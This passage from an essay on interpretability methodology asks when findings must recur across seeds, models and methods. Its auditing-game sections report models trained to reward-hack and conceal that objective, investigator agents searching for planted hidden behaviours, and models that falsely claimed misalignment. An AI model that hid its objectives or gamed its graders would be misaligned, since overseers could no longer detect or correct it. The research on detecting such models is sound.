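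Methods that search for a model's knowledge without labelled examples have run into a similar problem. Contrast-consistent search, which researchers introduced in 2022, takes a question and creates one version with the answer "yes" and one with "no". It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second prevents the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. The hope was that only something like the model's knowledge of the truth would satisfy both conditions.

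In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many properties other than truth satisfy these conditions equally well. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has an arbitrary property, such as mentioning a banana, and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of zero, whatever the correct answers are. The property a probe finds therefore depends on what is most prominent in the activations. When the researchers added distracting words or a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, the probes often tracked these instead of the truth.

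If one such property is prominent throughout the data, probes with different seeds will agree on it. Other unsupervised methods that look for the largest difference between the "yes" and "no" versions may agree too, because they also rely on the assumption that truth is the most prominent difference. Labels don't fully solve the problem, since Palit and colleagues' truthfulness probe relied partly on place names. As with toxicity and swear words, researchers can test for this with examples where the truth and the suspected alternative give opposite answers.

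## Which findings should have to recur, and where?

Recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding to be true, and what needs to recur depends on the scope of the claim. Suppose a developer trains one model to pursue a hidden goal, and an analyst warns that the model has it. Other models won't share the goal, so requiring every finding to recur across model seeds would mean rejecting a correct warning. But if a second analyst examined the same model with good tools and found no trace of the goal, that would be a reason to doubt the warning.

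### Three kinds of claim

An interpretability finding can describe one model, a class of models or a method. Each needs different kinds of recurrence:

| Claim | New method seed or settings | New model seed | Another scale or family | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This deployed model does X" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Models of this kind do X" | Yes, in each model | Yes | If the claim covers them | Yes |
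| "This method finds X" | Yes | Yes | If the claim covers them | No, but it needs cases with known answers |

A claim about a deployed model concerns one set of weights, so results from other networks can't refute it. The claim should hold on new prompts and under other defensible settings, and a second method with different weaknesses should support it. The analyses only have to agree on what is being claimed. They need to return the same edge if the claim is that this edge carries the signal, but not if the claim is only that GPT-2 small suppresses the repeated name. Further training changes the weights, so the developer has to repeat the analysis after each update.

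Testing a claim about a class of models requires a sample of them. If $p$ is the proportion of retrained networks that have a mechanism, the probability that $n$ of them all have it is $p^n$. If researchers find the mechanism in all nine seeds of a Pythia model, they can rule out proportions below about 72% with 95% confidence, since $0.72^9 \approx 0.05$. Finding it in all of fifty seeds, the number Bali and colleagues trained for most of their architectures, would raise the limit to 94%. Finding it in a single network rules out only proportions below 5%, which is very weak evidence that most models of that kind share it. If one of the nine seeds lacks the mechanism, then not all such models have it, though most still may.

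A claim about a method, such as "SAEs can reveal hidden goals", should hold for models trained in different ways. The method needn't agree with other methods, since a better method should find things the others miss. Researchers have to test the method on models where they already know the answer.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games provide such models. One group of researchers trains a model with a known problem, and other groups try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model whose objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the system that grades a model in training instead of doing what people want. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model separately. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The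 fourth could only send the model prompts, without access to its weights or training data.

Several analysts of this model should have been able to find the objective, though nobody expected it to turn up in other models. The researchers knew the right answer, so they didn't have to rely on the teams' agreement. In a real audit, requiring all four teams to agree would have meant rejecting a true finding because one team had weaker tools.

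People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, but AI agents can. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

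Unlike a recurrence rule, pooling can keep a good lead that only one agent has found. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would find it. The chance that more than half would find it is below 0.1%, so a majority vote would almost always discard the correct answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues show how much recurrence depends on the investigator's tools. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran an AI investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. For one model, which was biased against AI regulation, the table gives the number of runs that discovered the bias and the resulting chance that two independent runs would both discover it.

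| Tools | Successful runs | Chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 of 16 | 0.4% |
| Chat and SAEs | 8 of 16 | 25% |
| Chat and activation oracles | 14 of 16 | 77% |

The behaviour was present in every run, so each failure to find it was a failure of the search. With chat alone, 15 of 16 runs missed it, and it would have been wrong to conclude from their agreement that the model was unbiased. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the behaviour, all 16 would miss it 36% of the time. Repeated failure to find a behaviour is good evidence that it is absent only if the tools usually find similar behaviours that researchers have planted.

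Asking the second analyst to confirm a finding would be fairer than asking them to rediscover it. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to generate the right one from a large space of possibilities. Anthropic built another agent that designs a test for a behaviour from a description of it, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Single agents found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the hidden objective was not one of the behaviours tested.

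However, analysts who know what result to expect may be too ready to find it. The models' answers can also mislead them. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often claimed misalignment they didn't have, and the investigators followed these false leads. One safeguard is to give the second analyst several unlabelled models, only some of which should have the reported behaviour.

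The same experiments show why claims about methods need varied test models. Averaged across tools, the investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind. Tools that read or change a model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easier group, but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points in the harder one. A researcher who tested only one group would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether these tools help with the other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

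### The case for a strict rule

Regulators and people who decide whether to release a model usually can't check an interpretability analysis themselves, so they need results that don't depend on who did the work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several legal requirements. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that if they refuse credit because of someone's spending, they must identify the specific behaviour responsible.

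Neither rule prescribes a method or mentions recurrence. But if one analyst attributed a refusal to gambling and an equally competent one attributed it to late rent payments, the applicant wouldn't know what to change, and the lender could report whichever reason was more convenient. This is a strong argument for requiring analysts of the same model to agree, provided they have first agreed on which question to answer. Mahale has the same purpose in proposing that a company file a statement only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it. The argument gives no reason to require agreement across retrained models, because the lender used only one model to refuse the applicant.

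The argument for retraining is that a scientific theory should describe whatever stays the same from one model to the next. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit studies cover a single model, often at a single point in training, so a study may describe an accident of that model. They give the example of a claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects. If the neurons involved differ between models, the claim is at the wrong level of description.

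They also cite the history of selective neurons, which respond to only one class of input and once looked like a promising way to understand networks. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and then that they were a leftover from early training. Retraining alone might not have revealed this, since other networks could develop the same leftovers. Researchers needed interventions and a study of how the neurons developed to find it.

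Retraining also does not settle which of two explanations is right. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander's team gave conflicting accounts, and both passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, only a third study showed that each account was partly correct and that their methods had made the two incomparable.

### The case against

A strict rule would discard true findings about individual models, including some very important ones. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that even high-level mechanisms can vary between models, which then behave differently in unusual cases. Someone auditing a deployed model needs to know which mechanism it has, even if most retrained copies would have another. If less stable attention heads matter more in deep networks, as Bali and colleagues' noisy results suggest, the rule would also tend to remove important components from an explanation.

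Supporters of the rule can reply that researchers may still publish such findings as descriptions of one model. This is reasonable, but it means that a finding can count without recurring across seeds. The remaining dispute is how far researchers may generalise. Biderman and colleagues' argument is about scientific theories, and it supports retraining only for claims about more than one model. When they discuss how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, they make a similar distinction between what would happen after reshuffling the data and retraining, and how each example affected one particular model.

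Another objection is that retraining a frontier model even once would be too expensive for nearly everyone, let alone nine times. Researchers can retrain smaller models instead, but must then assume the result holds at the larger scale. They can also repeat only the last stage of training, fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 models by training small add-on modules for existing models, which is far cheaper than training from scratch. Repeating this stage with new seeds would test claims about what fine-tuning does, but not claims about mechanisms from the original training.

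The most serious objection is that the rule would reward methods for being stable rather than right. Developers would have an incentive to make methods that return the same answer every time, which a shared bias can achieve. Shared evidence can have a similar effect on analysts. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their investigators summaries of another AI tool's conversations with the model. In half of the runs with summaries, the investigators used their own questions to test ideas from them, such as that the model was trying to preserve itself. Investigators without the summaries almost never raised these ideas. Overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9% with the summaries, although they helped with some behaviours.

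Defenders of a strict rule would answer that recurrence should count only alongside controls, such as running the same analysis on randomised networks. Such controls are a good answer to artefacts that researchers have thought of, but if nobody has thought of the artefact, demanding more agreement from the same kind of method could increase confidence in a mistake.

How often a finding should have to recur also depends on the decision it informs. One credible sign of a hidden objective should be enough to delay a release and look further, because a false alarm usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model. Declaring the model safe requires much more evidence, including repeated searches with tools that have found planted objectives in similar models.

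### What the proposed standards require

Researchers have proposed several standards for interpretability claims, which differ in the kind of recurrence they require. The broadest is Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for assessing a claim through five lenses. These are construct (whether the claim names something well defined), measurement (whether the instruments are sound), internal (whether the evidence shows causation in the model studied), external (whether the result holds elsewhere) and interpretive (whether the wording fits the evidence). Recurrence with new methods falls mainly under measurement, and recurrence in new models falls under external validity. The lenses have a fixed order, so evidence from other models counts only after researchers have established the result in one model.

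Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* applies the lenses to 13 findings. It rates the Mary and John circuit "causally suggestive", which is lower than the "triangulated" rating it gives induction heads. In the detailed assessment, the strongest causal evidence is that the circuit's heads are necessary and sufficient. The evidence is weakest on whether the heads do only this task and whether something else could explain the effects. The circuit's faithfulness also depends on the ablation method. It is 87% with average ablation, but a later study by Miller and colleagues found that it drops below 50% with other kinds.

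Zero and average ablation don't count as independent methods under the framework, so agreement between them would add little support, but disagreement still counts against the circuit. This is sensible because methods that share most of their weaknesses should usually agree, which makes a conflict more informative than a match. The framework's independent comparison is between patching and a classifier based on the model's weights, and the estimated overlap between the circuits they identify is about 0.67. Circuits of equal size with this overlap would share 80% of their heads, far more than chance. To pass the framework's own version of Campbell and Fiske's test, the overlap would also have to exceed the overlap between circuits that one method finds for different tasks.

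Under the framework, a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension. Applied without regard to scope, this principle would penalise a claim about GPT-2 small for lacking evidence from other models. The framework avoids this in at least one case, where it classes the algorithm for modular addition in a toy transformer as "validated (within scope)". It also has about 27 criteria that require judgement, so a second assessor might reach different verdicts. Lin and Liu (2026) encountered this problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Two people coded 30 papers for unstated causal assumptions and confirmed that these were common, but some exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to list the assumptions behind each causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.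 This can reveal an error that every rerun would share, but it doesn't require anyone to repeat the analysis.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, treat reproducibility as necessary, along with falsifiability, but not sufficient. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. Suppose that every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent either the profession or the gender, and any number of reruns on similar text would support both readings. Only new cases, such as a female doctor, could show whether the model infers gender from profession. Lee and colleagues therefore also require an interpretation to make correct predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

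Their definition of reproducibility covers repeated runs and changes to the inputs, but doesn't specify whether to retrain the model. They also give each type of method a single rating, and rate probing as reproducible and SAEs as not reproducible. A single rating is too coarse for SAEs, since about half the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment reappeared in nearly every run.

Lan and colleagues want the research community to develop auditing guidelines on a shared platform, where people can also post replications and negative results. Their draft guidelines include checking features across several SAE runs and repeating experiments with different prompts, datasets and seeds. They illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors repeat part of the study with new seeds and equivalent prompts, and get similar results. They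 then notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that patching a component changes the probabilities as follows:

| | "Urgent" | "Non-urgent" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After patching | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but it hasn't risen relative to the probability of "non-urgent". In the imaginary audit, several components that had looked important have little or no effect on this relative probability, so the auditors reject the study's main claim even though the study's results had recurred. Lan and colleagues don't set thresholds for agreement, and they acknowledge that exhaustive checks may be too expensive for frontier models. Automation could reduce the cost of the simpler checks. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability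 research, partly by having an AI agent replicate them and compare the results with the originals.

A narrower proposal deals with analysts who watch their results as they come in. If they stop as soon as a circuit looks good enough, an ordinary confidence interval will be wrong more often than it should be. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average score with at least 95% probability, however often the analyst looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends the following distance on each side of the average after $n$ tests:

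$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total risk of error, in this case 0.05, and $\delta_n$ is the part allotted to the $n$th look, with the parts adding up to $\delta$ over an unlimited number of looks. After 2,000 tests the distance is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval whose sample size the analyst fixed in advance. A more efficient version, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduced the distance to about 0.005 in Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 small.

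The method also lets analysts focus on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. An intervention they test twice as often as planned gets half the weight, which keeps the average accurate. The guarantee applies only to the chosen prompts, interventions and score. In a test on an image classifier, a simplified version of the network scored at least 0.94 for fidelity when the interventions swapped up to 20% of its units on average, but only 0.67 on one measure when they swapped half.

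Asiaee's method certifies that a score would recur on new prompts of the same kind, which is useful for a claim about a deployed model. It doesn't cover retrained models or other methods, and it can't single out one explanation. On the Mary and John task, for example, Asiaee tested five circuits with 3 to 13 heads, and all five passed the test for restoring at least 95% of the model's preference for the correct name.
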